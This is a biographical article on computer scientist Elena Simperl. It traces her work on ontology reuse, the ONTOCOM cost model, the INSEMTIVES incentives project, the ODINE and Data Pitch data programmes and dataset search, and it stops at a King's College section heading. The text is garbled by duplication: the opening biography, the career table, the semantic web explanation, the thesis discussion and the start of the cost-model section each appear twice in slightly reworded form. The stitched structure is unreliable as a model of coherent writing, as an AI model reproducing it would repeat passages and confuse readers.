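# Elena Simperl: a career from semantic web research to King's College London and the Open Data Institute

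## Where did Elena Simperl train and begin her research?

Elena Simperl is a computer scientist who studies the data that artificial intelligence depends on and the people who produce it. According to her current staff profiles, King's College London's *Professor Elena Simperl* and the Open Data Institute's *Elena Simperl*, she is professor of computer science at King's and co-directs its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. She also directs research at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes the publication and sharing of data. Between 2002 and 2012, she worked in a narrower field at four universities in Germany and Austria, studying how people write formal descriptions of knowledge for the web, what that work costs, and why people volunteer for it.

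The dates below follow her own account in the University of Southampton's *Professor Elena Simperl* where it gives them. Most of the job titles, and the dates from 2016 to 2023, come from The Org's *Elena Simperl*, an entry in an online directory of organisations' staff. The last row comes from King's College London's *King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence appoints new co-Directors* (2025).

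| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Technical University of Munich | Research assistant |
| 2003–2007 | Free University of Berlin | Research assistant and doctoral student |
| 2007–2009 | Semantic Technology Institute, University of Innsbruck | Vice-director |
| 2010–2012 | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Assistant professor |
| 2012–2020 | University of Southampton | Associate professor, then professor from 2016 |
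| From 2020 | King's College London | Professor of computer science |
| From 2023 | Open Data Institute | Director of research |
| From June 2025 | King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Co-director |

### The semantic web and its ontologies

Suppose a job advertisement asks for a programmer in Tyrol, and a CV elsewhere on the web belongs to a Java developer in Innsbruck. A recruiter would see the match at once, but a program that compares words would miss it because the two texts share no important word. To find the match, the program would need data stating that a Java developer is a kind of programmer, that jobs and people have locations, and that Innsbruck is in Tyrol.

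In computer science, an ontology supplies that sort of background. It is a formal, shared description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. For example, "Java developer" sits below "programmer" in a hierarchy, and "lies in" connects a town to a region. Knowledge engineering, a branch of AI much older than the web, is the work of building and maintaining such explicit knowledge for computers to use. The semantic web is a plan, put forward by Tim Berners-Lee after he invented the web, to publish information in a form whose meaning software can process. Ontologies were to be its common vocabulary. If every recruiter and job-seeker described themselves using the same ontology, any program could match them.

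For people to share the same ontology, somebody has to write it, and everybody else has to use it rather than write their own. Most of Simperl's early research is about one of these two problems.

### Munich, Berlin and the thesis on reuse

Simperl earned a diploma in computer science (a German degree then roughly equivalent to a master's today) at the Technical University of Munich and worked there for a year afterwards. In 2003 she moved to the Free University of Berlin for her doctorate. The TUM Institute for Advanced Study's *Elena Simperl* confirms both degrees. AcademicInfluence.com's page *Elena Simperl* wrongly credits her with a bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate from Karlsruhe, though it also quotes a Wikipedia biography that correctly gives Munich and Berlin. She worked at Karlsruhe and Innsbruck but did not study at either.

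The Free University accepted her thesis, *A Contextual Approach to Ontology Reuse*, on 28 February 2007. She published it under the name Elena Pâslaru-Bontaş, so a search for "Simperl" can miss it. Robert Tolksdorf was the first referee, and Robert Meersman and Dieter Fensel were the others.

Pâslaru-Bontaş (2007) surveyed the literature and carried out two case studies to learn what determines whether reusing an existing ontology is feasible. *Reusing ontologies on the Semantic Web* (Simperl, 2009), a later journal article, covers much of the same ground. In each of its two cases, one in eHealth and one in eRecruitment, she built a new ontology from material already on the web. She defines reuse as a process that takes existing ontological knowledge as its input and produces a new ontology. In theory, reuse lowers costs, makes applications interoperable, and improves ontologies because more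 people check them, but in practice it seldom happened. Swoogle, a specialised search engine, had found around 10,000 public ontologies. A few had spread widely, such as FOAF, a small vocabulary for describing people and whom they know. The rest, many of which covered the same or neighbouring subjects, were hardly used outside the projects that had produced them.

Simperl gives several reasons. One is a trade-off that no tool removes. An ontology designed without a particular use in mind tends to be too general, so whoever reuses it must add the missing detail. An ontology built closely around one task has the detail, but little of it transfers. Experts in the same field also hold different views of it, sometimes their own and sometimes their employer's, and some are unwilling to share what they know. She attributes the remaining difficulties to the semantic web being young. Most of its ontologies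 had so far served closed systems or demonstrations, and methods and tools for reuse were still in development.

The earlier case studies in her survey show how much work reusing ontologies could take. To build an ontology of environmental pollutants, Gómez-Pérez and Rojas-Amaya started from two existing ones, for chemistry and for units of measurement. They worked backwards from the code to the conceptual model, corrected it, and implemented it again. The sources contained several hundred concepts at most, but the work was all manual and took 18 months. Uschold and Healy reused an ontology of engineering mathematics to add unit conversion and consistency checks to a simple software tool. They thought reuse had been worthwhile, but this was a subjective judgement, and they too had trouble with automatic translation between formats.

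Simperl still saw reasons for optimism about reuse. The web gave every concept its own address, so search engines could find it, and standard languages were replacing the incompatible formats of the 1990s. Machines could also inspect what these concepts meant, which was never true of the components that software engineers had struggled to reuse for decades.

Whether an ontology is worth reusing depends on the ontology itself, the application that needs it, and how the engineers work. In her thesis, Pâslaru-Bontaş designed a method that guides engineers according to all three. To support it, she devised a metadata model, a structured, machine-readable way to record the characteristics of an ontology that matter for reuse. People rarely fill in such records by hand, so she added heuristics that derive part of the metadata automatically, and built a prototype platform around them. The metadata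 helped with judging candidate ontologies and matching the concepts of one against those of another.

She evaluated the result by comparing reuse with and without her method in case studies, collecting expert reviews, and testing the software on sample data. She concluded that the approach reduced effort and produced ontologies better suited to their purpose in two kinds of application, information retrieval and semantic annotation (attaching machine-readable labels to content). Although she was assessing her own method and her conclusion was limited to these applications, she provided more evidence than came with many proposals in this area. She has remained interested in metadata long after that particular model, and nearly twenty years later she co-chairs the group that develops Croissant, a format for describing machine learning datasets.

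### What does an ontology cost?

If reuse is meant to save money, someone should know what building an ontology costs in the first place. In 2006 nobody had published a model for estimating it. That year Simperl, Tempich and Sure, in *ONTOCOM*, proposed one. Christoph Tempich and York Sure were at Karlsruhe, Simperl still in Berlin. They borrowed the approach from software engineering, where managers had long used formulas fitted to past projects:

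PM = A × Size^α × ∏ CDᵢ

The symbols mean the following.

- **PM** is the effort in person-months, one person-month being one person's work for a month.
- **A** is a baseline, also in person-months, for a project in which everything is normal. The experts who set the starting values chose 3.12.
- **Size** is the expected number of entities in the finished ontology, in thousands. Concepts, relations, logical rules and hand-made instances all count, and so does anything taken over from another ontology.
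- **α** governs how quickly effort grows with size.
- **CDᵢ** are the cost drivers, and the sign ∏ means that one multiplies them all together. A driver has the value 1 in a normal project. A value above 1 raises the estimate and a value below 1 lowers it.

The drivers fall into three groups. Some describe the product, including how complicated the subject is and how much documentation the client wants. Others describe the team's ability, experience and turnover, and the last two cover tools and work across several sites. The user rates each driver from Very Low to Very High against written criteria. For the complexity of the conceptual model, a bare list of concepts rates Very Low, which multiplies the effort by 0.28. A model with many constraints, many instances and no ready-made patterns rates Very High, which multiplies the effort by 1.72.

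After calibration, α was 0.5, so the estimated effort grows with the square root of the ontology's size. An ontology four times as large takes twice the effort, whereas it would take four times the effort if α were 1. With the experts' starting value for A and every driver at 1, an ontology of 1,000 entities would take 3.12 person-months and one of 4,000 entities 6.24. If the smaller one also had a Very High conceptual complexity, its estimate would rise to about 5.4. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since the calibration also adjusted the starting values. Simperl and colleagues inferred that very large ontologies are economically feasible. A cautious reader might question "very large" because, according to the paper, few of the projects used in the calibration had more than 1,000 entities.

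## Where did Elena Simperl train and begin her research?

Elena Simperl is a computer scientist who works on the data that artificial intelligence depends on and the people who produce it. Her current staff profiles, King's College London's *Professor Elena Simperl* and the Open Data Institute (ODI)'s *Elena Simperl*, show that she is professor of computer science at King's and co-directs its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. She also directs research at the ODI, a British non-profit that promotes the publication and sharing of data. She began in a narrower field. Between 2002 and 2012, at four universities in Germany and Austria, she studied how people write formal descriptions of knowledge for the web, what that work costs, and why people volunteer for it.

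The dates below follow her own account in the University of Southampton's *Professor Elena Simperl* where it covers them. Most of the job titles, and the later dates up to 2023, come from The Org's *Elena Simperl*, an entry in an online staff directory. The last row comes from King's College London's *King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence appoints new co-Directors* (2025).

| Years | Institution | Post |
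|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Technical University of Munich | Research assistant |
| 2003–2007 | Free University of Berlin | Research assistant and doctoral student |
| 2007–2009 | Semantic Technology Institute, University of Innsbruck | Vice-director |
| 2010–2012 | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Assistant professor |
| 2012–2020 | University of Southampton | Associate professor, then professor from 2016 |
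| From 2020 | King's College London | Professor of computer science |
| From 2023 | Open Data Institute | Director of research |
| From June 2025 | King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Co-director |

### The semantic web and its ontologies

If a job advertisement asks for a programmer in Tyrol and a CV elsewhere on the web belongs to a Java developer in Innsbruck, a recruiter would see the match at once. A program that compares words would miss it, because the two texts share no important words. To find the match, the program would need data stating that a Java developer is a kind of programmer and that Innsbruck is in Tyrol.

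In computer science, an ontology supplies that sort of background. It is a formal, shared description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. For example, it might place "Java developer" below "programmer" in a hierarchy, or use "lies in" to connect a town to a region. Knowledge engineering, a branch of AI older than the web, is the work of building and maintaining such explicit knowledge for computers to use. The semantic web is Tim Berners-Lee's plan, proposed after he invented the web, to publish information in a form whose meaning software can process. Ontologies were meant to be its common vocabulary. If every recruiter and job-seeker used the same one, any program could match people to jobs.

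Sharing an ontology is hard because somebody has to write it, and then everybody else has to use it rather than write their own. Most of Simperl's early research is about one of these two problems.

### Munich, Berlin and the thesis on reuse

Simperl took a diploma in computer science (a German degree roughly equivalent to a master's) at the Technical University of Munich and worked there for another year. In 2003 she moved to the Free University of Berlin, where she took her doctorate. TUM Institute for Advanced Study's *Elena Simperl* confirms both degrees. AcademicInfluence.com's *Elena Simperl* wrongly credits her with a bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate from Karlsruhe, but also quotes a Wikipedia biography that correctly gives Munich and Berlin. She worked at Karlsruhe and Innsbruck rather than studying there.

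The Free University accepted her thesis, *A Contextual Approach to Ontology Reuse*, on 28 February 2007. She published it under the name Elena Pâslaru-Bontaş, so a search for "Simperl" can miss it. Robert Tolksdorf was the first referee, and the others were Robert Meersman and Dieter Fensel.

Pâslaru-Bontaş (2007) used a literature survey and two case studies to investigate what makes it feasible to reuse an existing ontology. A later journal article, *Reusing ontologies on the Semantic Web* (Simperl, 2009), covers much of the same ground. Its two case studies are in eHealth and eRecruitment, and in each she built ontologies from material already on the web. Ontologies were seldom reused, although in theory reuse would lower costs, help applications work together, and improve the ontologies because more people would check them. There were around 10,000 public ontologies, according to the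 specialised search engine Swoogle. A few were widely used, such as FOAF, a small vocabulary for describing people and whom they know. The rest, many of which covered the same or related subjects, were hardly used outside the setting where they were developed.

Simperl gives several reasons why ontologies are difficult to reuse. The first is a trade-off that better software would not remove. An ontology designed independently of any particular use tends to be too general, so whoever reuses it must add the missing detail, while little of the detail in an ontology built closely around one task transfers to others. Experts in the same field also hold different personal or organisational views of it, and some are unwilling to share what they know. She attributes the remaining difficulties to the field being young. Most semantic web ontologies had so far been used in closed systems or demonstrations,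 and methods and tools for reuse were still being developed.

The earlier case studies in her survey show how much labour reusing ontologies could take. To build an ontology of environmental pollutants, Gómez-Pérez and Rojas-Amaya started from existing ones for chemistry and units of measurement. They worked backwards from the code to the underlying conceptual model, corrected the model, and implemented it again. The ontologies contained several hundred concepts at most, but the work was all manual and took 18 months. Uschold and Healy reused an ontology of engineering mathematics to add unit conversion and consistency checks to a simple software tool. They considered reuse worthwhile, though this was a subjective judgement, and they reported difficulties with automatic translation.

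She saw reasons for optimism. The web gives every concept its own address, which makes ontologies easier to find, and standard languages could end the incompatibility of older formats. Because ontologies are formal, she also expected software to take over some of the work of finding and combining them.

Whether an ontology is worth reusing depends on the ontology itself, the application that needs it, and how the engineers go about the work, so in her thesis Pâslaru-Bontaş designed a context-based method that takes account of all three. To support it, she devised a metadata model, a structured, machine-readable way to record the characteristics of an ontology that matter to someone considering reusing it. Filling in these records by hand is tedious, so she added heuristics that derive part of the metadata automatically, and built a prototype platform around them. The metadata then helped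 with judging candidate ontologies and matching the concepts of one against those of another.

She evaluated her method by comparing ontology reuse with and without it in case studies, collecting expert reviews, and testing the software on sample data. She concluded that the method reduced effort and produced ontologies better suited to their purpose, at least in information retrieval and semantic annotation (attaching machine-readable labels to content). However, she was evaluating her own method, and the evaluation covered only one class of application.

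### What does an ontology cost?

If reuse is meant to save money, someone should know what building an ontology costs in the first place. In 2006, as far as Simperl and her co-authors knew, nobody had published a model for estimating it. That year Simperl, Tempich and Sure, in *ONTOCOM*, proposed one. Christoph Tempich and York Sure were at Karlsruhe, Simperl still in Berlin. They borrowed the approach from software engineering, where managers had long used formulas fitted to past projects:

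PM = A × Size^α × ∏ CDᵢ

- PM is the effort in person-months, one person-month being one person's work for a month.
- A is a baseline, also in person-months, for a project in which everything is normal. Its starting value was 3.12.
- Size is the expected number of entities in the finished ontology, in thousands. Concepts, relations, logical rules and hand-made instances all count, and so does anything taken over from another ontology.
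- α governs how quickly effort grows with size.
- CDᵢ are the cost drivers, and the sign ∏ means that one multiplies them all together. A driver has the value 1 in a normal project; a higher value raises the estimate and a lower one reduces it.

Some drivers describe the product, such as the complexity of the subject or the amount of documentation the project needs. Others describe the team's ability, experience and turnover, and the last two cover tools and work across several sites. The user rates each driver from Very Low to Very High against written criteria. For the complexity of the conceptual model, a bare list of concepts counts as Very Low and multiplies the effort by 0.28, while a model with instances, many constraints and no ready-made patterns counts as Very High and multiplies it by 1.72.

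After calibration, α was 0.5, so estimated effort grows with the square root of an ontology's size, and an ontology four times as large takes only twice the effort. With the starting value for A and every driver at 1, an ontology of 1,000 entities would take 3.12 person-months and one of 4,000 entities would take 6.24. If the smaller one had Very High conceptual complexity, its estimate would rise to about 5.4. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since A was open to calibration. Simperl and colleagues inferred that very large ontologies are economically feasible. This is a big extrapolation because, as they admit, they had comparatively few projects with more than 1,000 entities.

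The numbers came partly from judgement and partly from data. Five ontology engineers first estimated how much each driver matters. Two further groups of experts, twelve people in all, then reviewed the model, and their criticism led to changes. For example, the first draft had left out the work of evaluating a finished ontology. Some reviewers also objected that a logical rule takes more thought than a simple concept and should not count the same towards size. Simperl and her co-authors wrote down a weighted formula in response but postponed using it until they had more data.

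The data came from 36 structured interviews about real projects, around half of them with people in industry. Most of the ontologies were small, with a median of 330 entities and a median building time of two and a half months. A regression on so few cases gives unreliable estimates, so the team combined it with the experts' opinions by Bayesian analysis, which gives more weight to whichever source varies less. For conceptual complexity, the experts largely agreed that the highest multiplier should be 6.17 times the lowest. The project data gave 7.05, but with much more scatter, so the combined figure of 6.29 was close to the experts' estimate.

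Of the 36 projects, 75% fell within plus or minus 75% of the effort the model predicted, and 32% within plus or minus 30%. A manager given an estimate of four person-months would have to allow for anything from one to seven, and one project in four would still fall outside that range. The team called this quite accurate for a very first model and aimed to bring 75% of projects within 20%. The test was lenient because it used the same projects the formula had been fitted to, so the model would probably have done worse on new ones.

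Two of the findings are more interesting than the accuracy, and one relates directly to the thesis. Six in ten of the ontologies reused existing ones, which supplied half of their entities on average, but the share of reused material was barely correlated with the effort (−0.10). Most interviewees reported major difficulties in translating and modifying the reused material, and this work took up most of the time they had hoped to save.

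The other finding was that, oddly, abler and more experienced teams appeared to take longer. Simperl and her co-authors suspected an artefact. The academics in the sample had more experience than the people from industry, and they may also have spent longer on their ontologies for reasons unrelated to skill, since research and commercial projects have different incentives. The estimate for ability was statistically the weakest in the model, so that result may not need explaining. The result for experience was much firmer, and the academics' slower pace seems a reasonable guess at the cause, though the researchers did not test it.

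To improve the model's predictions, Simperl, Popov and Bürger (2009), in *ONTOCOM revisited*, recalibrated it on 148 projects, four times as many as before. They reported that prediction improved by up to 50%, though the typical gain was presumably smaller. They also produced a software tool that let project managers apply the model and recalibrate it on their own records. The tool may matter more than the reported improvement, because experience in other branches of engineering suggests that a formula fitted to one company predicts better than a general one.

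A companion survey, presumably of the same 148 projects, ran from October 2008 to March 2009. Simperl, Mochol and Buerger (2010) concluded from it, in *Achieving maturity*, that ontology engineering had become an established discipline, with methods and tools that practitioners accepted. They also concluded that it still needed to be adapted to particular industries and that its economics needed to be better understood.

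### Innsbruck, Karlsruhe and the question of motivation

By then Simperl had left Berlin. In April 2007 she became vice-director of the Semantic Technology Institute (STI) at Innsbruck, which had begun in 2002 as a research group under Dieter Fensel, one of her thesis referees, according to RENDER's *STI Innsbruck, University of Innsbruck*. She left in 2009 according to her Southampton page, in December of that year according to The Org, and in 2010 according to a conference biography, SEMANTiCS's *Elena Simperl*. All three list her in Karlsruhe from 2010, so the dates probably differ by only weeks.

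Her main project from the Innsbruck years took up a question that a cost formula leaves open. ONTOCOM estimates how much human work an ontology needs; it has nothing to offer on why people would do that work, especially unpaid. INSEMTIVES, whose name runs "incentives" and "semantics" together, lasted from April 2009 to March 2012 with €3.5 million from the European Union, and Simperl coordinated it from Innsbruck. (Her profile at the TUM Institute for Advanced Study puts it at €1.1 million, which may be her own institute's share.)

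Much research at the time aimed to have software generate semantic data without human involvement. According to *Bridging the gap between human and computational intelligence*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project argued against relying on automatic methods because, though improved, they still required a great deal of manual effort. Some tasks are inherently human. People have to agree on a shared ontology, and someone has to recognise what a photograph or video is about. This led to a vicious circle in which applications had little to offer users without a critical mass of semantic data, and nobody had a reason to produce the data without useful applications.

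To break the circle, the project recruited economists and social scientists as well as software engineers, from eight countries. INSEMTIVES's *Project Periodic Report* for the second year describes how the team developed a procedure for designing applications around users' motives, with methods from organisational management and the social sciences, and made annotation easier with software that suggests annotations instead of presenting an empty box. To make the work enjoyable, the partners also built a series of "semantic games" and an application called L!NKS that brought annotation to Facebook and the photo site Flickr.

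Three case studies in telecommunications, online marketplaces and virtual worlds were to test the ideas. By March 2011 each had a working prototype and had been through initial user experiments. Larger trials, due that year, would compare incentives by the quantity and quality of the data people produced.

Simperl later drew the work together in a short book with Roberta Cuel, who studies organisations at the University of Trento, and Martin Stein of the University of Siegen. Simperl, Cuel and Stein start from the position that useful human contributions will always be scarce, however good the incentives. They therefore favour leaving machines to do what they do reliably and using people where they add most for the effort involved, which applies ONTOCOM's reasoning to volunteers. Their case studies cover employees who annotate their company's content, a community that describes web services,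 and games that produce semantic data as a by-product of play. The employees are perhaps the hardest case, since annotation adds a chore to a paid job and mostly helps whoever searches for the document later. The book's examples led mainly to design questions: does the task suit the people one hopes to attract, what keeps the quality of contributions high, and what will bring in enough contributors?

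Simperl moved to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in January 2010, nine months after INSEMTIVES began. The annual report of her new institute, AIFB (2012), lists her as *Akademische Rätin*, a salaried academic rank that her English biographies translate as assistant professor. She joined the knowledge management group of Rudi Studer, who had helped make Karlsruhe a centre of semantic web research. Fensel had been Studer's first doctoral student, and Simperl's ONTOCOM co-authors had worked at the same institute.

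Simperl continued her work on incentives at the institute, which was responsible for that part of ACTIVE, a European project that helped companies capture what their employees know but never write down. She also worked on PlanetData, a €3 million network that supported organisations in publishing large datasets on the web. A third project, RENDER, responded to the worry that filters which show people only what matches their preferences hide other points of view. It developed software to make the diversity of opinion on the web visible. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association behind Wikipedia, led one of the project's case studies, and in 2011 Simperl and colleagues from RENDER presented a dashboard that displayed the diversity of knowledge in Wikipedia. Denny Vrandečić, later known as a founder of the open knowledge graph Wikidata, worked in the same group and wrote several papers with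 her. She left for Southampton in November 2012.

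## What did she do at the University of Southampton?

Simperl spent just over seven years at Southampton. She ran two European programmes there that paid small companies to build products from other organisations' data, and she studied how people find datasets and make sense of them.

She stayed until January 2020, according to *Pioneering transnational open data innovation ecosystems*, which the university submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the national assessment of British university research. She joined the Web and Internet Science group, where her colleagues included Berners-Lee, Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt. Under Shadbolt, the university had just co-founded the ODI. The 2016 date for her promotion to professor comes only from The Org, but it is consistent with the university's *New Europe-wide data accelerator launched* (2017), which gives her that title in April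 2017. According to TUM, she was also a Turing Fellow before she left for King's. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives this title to researchers at universities.

Open data is data that anyone may use, change and share. It was closely related to her earlier work, because an ontology is a structure that has to be filled with data, and governments had started to supply some. Her new group's research had contributed to data.gov.uk, the British government's data portal, and the group had concluded that publishing data is only a first step. People with a real problem usually have to combine several sources, and the organisations that hold data often need help to see how it could be used.

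### ODINE

Simperl directed the Open Data Incubator for Europe (ODINE), which ran from 2015 to 2017 with €7.8 million from the European Union. Southampton received about €6.2 million of this and presumably passed most of it on to companies, because the grants came to about €5.6 million.

Seven partners ran the programme. According to the original plan in CORDIS, the ODI, the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and Wayra, the start-up accelerator of the telecoms company Telefónica, were to mentor the companies. Telefónica also offered computing infrastructure. The Guardian and the Open Knowledge Foundation were there to publicise the programme, and the Guardian published 74 articles about it.

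A company entered by sending a short proposal to one of a series of open competitions. The winners joined in groups, eight in all, the first in September 2015 and the last in November 2016. Each company received a grant of up to €100,000 and six months of support, which included training, a mentor, help with publicity and introductions to possible customers. ODINE received over 1,100 applications from more than 700 companies and accepted 57, about 8% of the companies that applied. The average grant was about €98,000, so nearly all of them must have received close to the maximum. (The project's final report to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, counts 56 companies and €5.4 million.)

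IDC's *Impact Assessment of ODINE Programme* (2017) found that 31 of the 57 companies had started in 2014 or later and that only 14% had more than ten employees. Seventeen were British and ten German. Plume Labs forecast air quality street by street, and RESC.info gave fire brigades local data so that they could reach the residents most at risk. Such firms depend heavily on what governments publish. Implisense, a German company that sells business information, could not offer many of the same services as OpenCorporates, a similar British company, because the German company register was closed, while OpenCorporates could use the whole British one.

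In ODINE's *Creating a European ecosystem for data innovation*, Simperl explained that incubators normally have a physical home, but ODINE had none and had to work almost entirely online to serve the whole EU on its budget. She thought a later version might try hubs in perhaps ten countries, each covering fewer sectors. The final report also mentions that companies from different industries and countries struggled to help one another.

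### What did ODINE achieve?

The firmest figures are the €22.5 million in investment, sales and efficiencies and the 268 new jobs that the companies reported while on the programme. Simperl said the companies had "generated four times the original investment". This is right if the original investment means the grants, but the multiple is just under three against the full €7.8 million. The €22.5 million also includes money that the companies raised from investors and other funders rather than earned.

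The better-known figures, €110 million in revenue for 2016 to 2020 and 784 jobs, are forecasts that the consultancy IDC made in 2017. IDC describes its assessment as independent. The Open Data Institute, a partner in ODINE that mentored its companies, calls it "our impact assessment" and lists carrying out such an assessment among its tasks in the project.

IDC surveyed the companies, received 42 answers, and filled the gaps from an earlier survey by ODINE. It then modelled their revenue, assuming that a company would earn about €7,500 per team member in its first year on the market, adjusted for its product and the number of countries it sold to. IDC applied growth rates to this figure and checked the results against the companies' own expectations. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 56% of new firms close within five years. IDC lowered this to 26% on the grounds that companies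 in accelerators survive more often, so part of ODINE's estimated benefit was an assumption of the model.

IDC expected the surviving companies to employ 784 people in total in 2020. In its summary, IDC misleadingly calls these "jobs created", but the companies already employed 546 people in 2016.

IDC had no proper comparison group either. It contacted unsuccessful applicants from a list of 87 until it had ten interviews. Three of the ten had dropped their idea for lack of money, three had gone ahead with fewer features, and three had launched with other investors' help. IDC used these interviews and some published statistics to choose its assumptions for a world without ODINE, in which 40% of the companies fail and revenue grows more slowly.

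| | 2016 | 2020, with ODINE (forecast) | 2020, without ODINE (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 57 | 42 | 34 |
| Employees | 546 | 784 | 556 |
| Revenue, 2016–2020 | – | €110 million | €57 million |

IDC's estimate of ODINE's effect is €53 million and 228 jobs, the difference between the last two columns. IDC also reported that each euro of EU money would yield up to 14 euros in revenue, but this counts everything the companies would earn. Counting only the difference between the two scenarios gives about seven euros. Even that is closer to an informed guess than a measurement, since the scenarios differ only in IDC's assumptions.

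The companies themselves thought ODINE had helped. Of those that responded, 97% said they would have taken longer to reach the market without it, and 21% said they would have dropped the idea. On a scale of one to five, they rated the money highest (4.7), then access to open data (3.8), with introductions to investors last (below three). The most telling answer for a programme meant to promote open data may be that 31% would not have used any without ODINE, though the rest presumably would have.

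### Data Pitch

"Open data is just one piece of the puzzle," Simperl said as ODINE ended. Her next programme, Data Pitch (2017–2019), dealt with shared data, which its owner releases to chosen users on agreed terms. Many companies hold useful data that they would never publish but might share with a start-up in this way. Southampton again led, with the ODI, the Portuguese innovation company Beta-i and the French data marketplace Dawex. The EU committed €7.1 million, including €4.8 million in grants for the start-ups. Southampton received about €5.9 million, but Simperl's TUM profile gives the award as €1 million, roughly what would remain after the university had paid out the grants.

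Like ODINE, Data Pitch offered start-ups up to €100,000 and six months of support, but it also matched some of them with organisations that supplied data. In a "provider challenge", an organisation such as Deutsche Bahn, Bloomberg or the Met Office, Britain's weather service, set a problem and supplied the data, and Data Pitch found a start-up to work on it. For example, the Austrian packaging company Greiner shared data from five factories with OBUU, a Spanish firm whose software estimates the risk that a spare part will be out of stock when a machine breaks down. In a "sector challenge", Data Pitch named only a field, such as tourism or energy, and the start-up had to bring its own data partner. The team also drafted the data-sharing agreements, which a five-person company would have struggled to negotiate with a national railway.

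Two reviewers read each application. In the first round, they scored the idea out of 30, its likely impact out of 30, and the team and budget out of 40. A score above 60 normally led to an interview with three experts, and the data's owner also sat in for provider challenges. Over two rounds, Data Pitch received 239 applications, interviewed 115 companies and funded 47. It paid 30% of each grant at the start, 30% after a review at four months, and the rest when the company met its final milestone.

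The consortium commissioned the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the programme. *Data Pitch evaluation* (Godel, Landzaat and Perkins, 2019) is based on survey answers from 41 of the 47 start-ups, fortnightly progress figures for all 47, and interviews with 17 start-ups and six data providers.

Their strongest finding is that most of the start-ups could not have obtained the same or similar data without Data Pitch, especially in the provider challenges, where 17 of the 18 start-ups worked with an organisation from another country. The amounts of data were modest (over three-quarters of the start-ups received 10 gigabytes or less), which suggests that getting permission had been a bigger obstacle than technology. One data provider estimated that its start-up's work had cut the cost of a business process by 35%.

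The commercial results were uneven. The start-ups' sales during their six months totalled €1.8 million, but 21 of the 47 sold nothing and the median was €1,550. They raised €3.9 million in investment, €1.6 million of which went to one company. Godel and his co-authors also report a "return on investment" of 103% a year after the programme. This figure is total sales divided by the programme's cost, so it leaves out what the start-ups spent to make those sales, and it uses data from only part of the first cohort.

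The evaluators surveyed unsuccessful applicants to find out what would have happened without the funding, and received nine replies. The funded start-ups had attracted more outside investment and hired more people than these nine, but there was no evidence that their revenue had grown faster. The evaluators then projected both groups forward to 2022 and estimated that the start-ups would add 407 employees with Data Pitch and 202 without it. The revenue projection was lower with Data Pitch (€36 million a year) than without it (€72 million).

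Taken literally, the revenue comparison would mean that the programme halved its start-ups' revenue. Godel and colleagues advise against this reading because rejected companies that had done well were probably more likely to answer, and a few exceptional firms drive both projections. This seems right. But the employment comparison relies on the same nine replies, and it would be odd to trust them for jobs and not for revenue. The evaluators conclude that Data Pitch improved its start-ups' commercial performance, which is more than these comparisons can support, but they make a much better case that it opened up data.

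The evaluators had hoped to use a stronger method, a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. A company scoring 61 is probably about as good as one scoring 59, so if the first is far more likely to get in, comparing companies on either side of the cut-off comes close to a randomised experiment. The scores were suitable for this method because the chance of selection jumped by about 29 percentage points at the cut-off. But the evaluators lacked information about how the rejected companies had fared. Employment figures, for instance, existed for only around 30% of all applicants. The evaluators recommended that future programmes plan their evaluation from the start and consider obliging participants to keep sharing their results.

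The interviews also revealed practical problems. Some data providers were not ready to provide data in a usable form, and some collaborations suffered when the employee who had championed them left. Several providers thought six months was too short to build a product from scratch, and start-ups that already had a product tended to do better. The evaluators suggested a preparatory phase for the data providers, who needed almost as much help as the start-ups.

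### The 2021 impact case study

In its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the university combined the two programmes and gave their economic impact up to the end of 2020 as €132 million, "independently estimated", with 896 jobs created. These totals match the sum of IDC's forecast for ODINE (€110 million and 784 jobs) and the ODI's figures for Data Pitch (€22.4 million and 112 jobs). The ODI, a partner in both programmes, compiled its figures mainly from its own surveys of the start-ups. So most of each total is a forecast, and the jobs again include people whom the companies already employed.

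The case study is more convincing where it describes what particular people did with the research. An adviser to the Dutch city of Delft said ODINE's findings had persuaded the city to publish its raw data as well as the cleaned version, and that the city had passed the lessons on to 12 to 16 neighbouring authorities. In Britain, a government review of the AI industry had recommended data trusts, legal structures in which an independent steward looks after data for others. The government's Office for AI and the Turing Institute asked Simperl what she had learned from her programmes about sharing data that is not open, and she and her colleague Johanna Walker wrote a white paper on how data trusts might engage people. A policy adviser at the Office for AI said the paper had helped them "map out the data sharing landscape".

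### Finding and understanding datasets

Both programmes helped companies that already knew roughly what data they wanted, but finding it can be a problem in itself. A search engine can compare a query with the text of a web page, but a table of pollution readings is mostly numbers, so the engine has to rely on whatever title and metadata the publisher supplied. After finding the table, the searcher still has to work out what the columns mean and whether the figures can be trusted.

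Simperl worked on this through the European Data Portal, which opened in 2015 with 240,000 datasets. Her part was an analysis of how people used datasets on 78 portals in 35 European countries, which led to guidelines for portal designers. The funding was about €80,000 at first and €209,000 in a second contract, much less than ODINE's.

Laura Koesten led several of the related studies. In 2017 she, Emilia Kacprzak, Simperl and Jeni Tennison, then chief executive of the ODI, published *The Trials and Tribulations of Working with Structured Data*, about how people look for data. *Everything you always wanted to know about a dataset* (2020) covers how to summarise a dataset for someone deciding whether to use it. The same year, Adriane Chapman, Simperl and five co-authors published *Dataset search*, a survey of research on finding data, in a leading database journal. Another paper from 2020,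 *Dataset Reuse*, returned to reuse, the subject of Simperl's doctoral thesis, but covered datasets instead of ontologies.

She also remained interested in what people can do that software cannot. QROWD (2017–2019) built a platform for analysing city transport data that combined automatic methods with crowdsourcing, which divides a task among many people, usually online. Data Stories (2017–2021), which received £693,000 from a British research council, was a project to find ways to help the public engage with data when many people distrusted facts and figures. She had moved to King's by the time it ended.

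## What has she worked on at King's College London?

Simperl has been professor of computer science at King's since 2020. Much of her research there is about knowledge that volunteers and software build together, especially Wikidata, the open knowledge graph that supplies the fact boxes on Wikipedia. She has also moved into university leadership.

### The King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence

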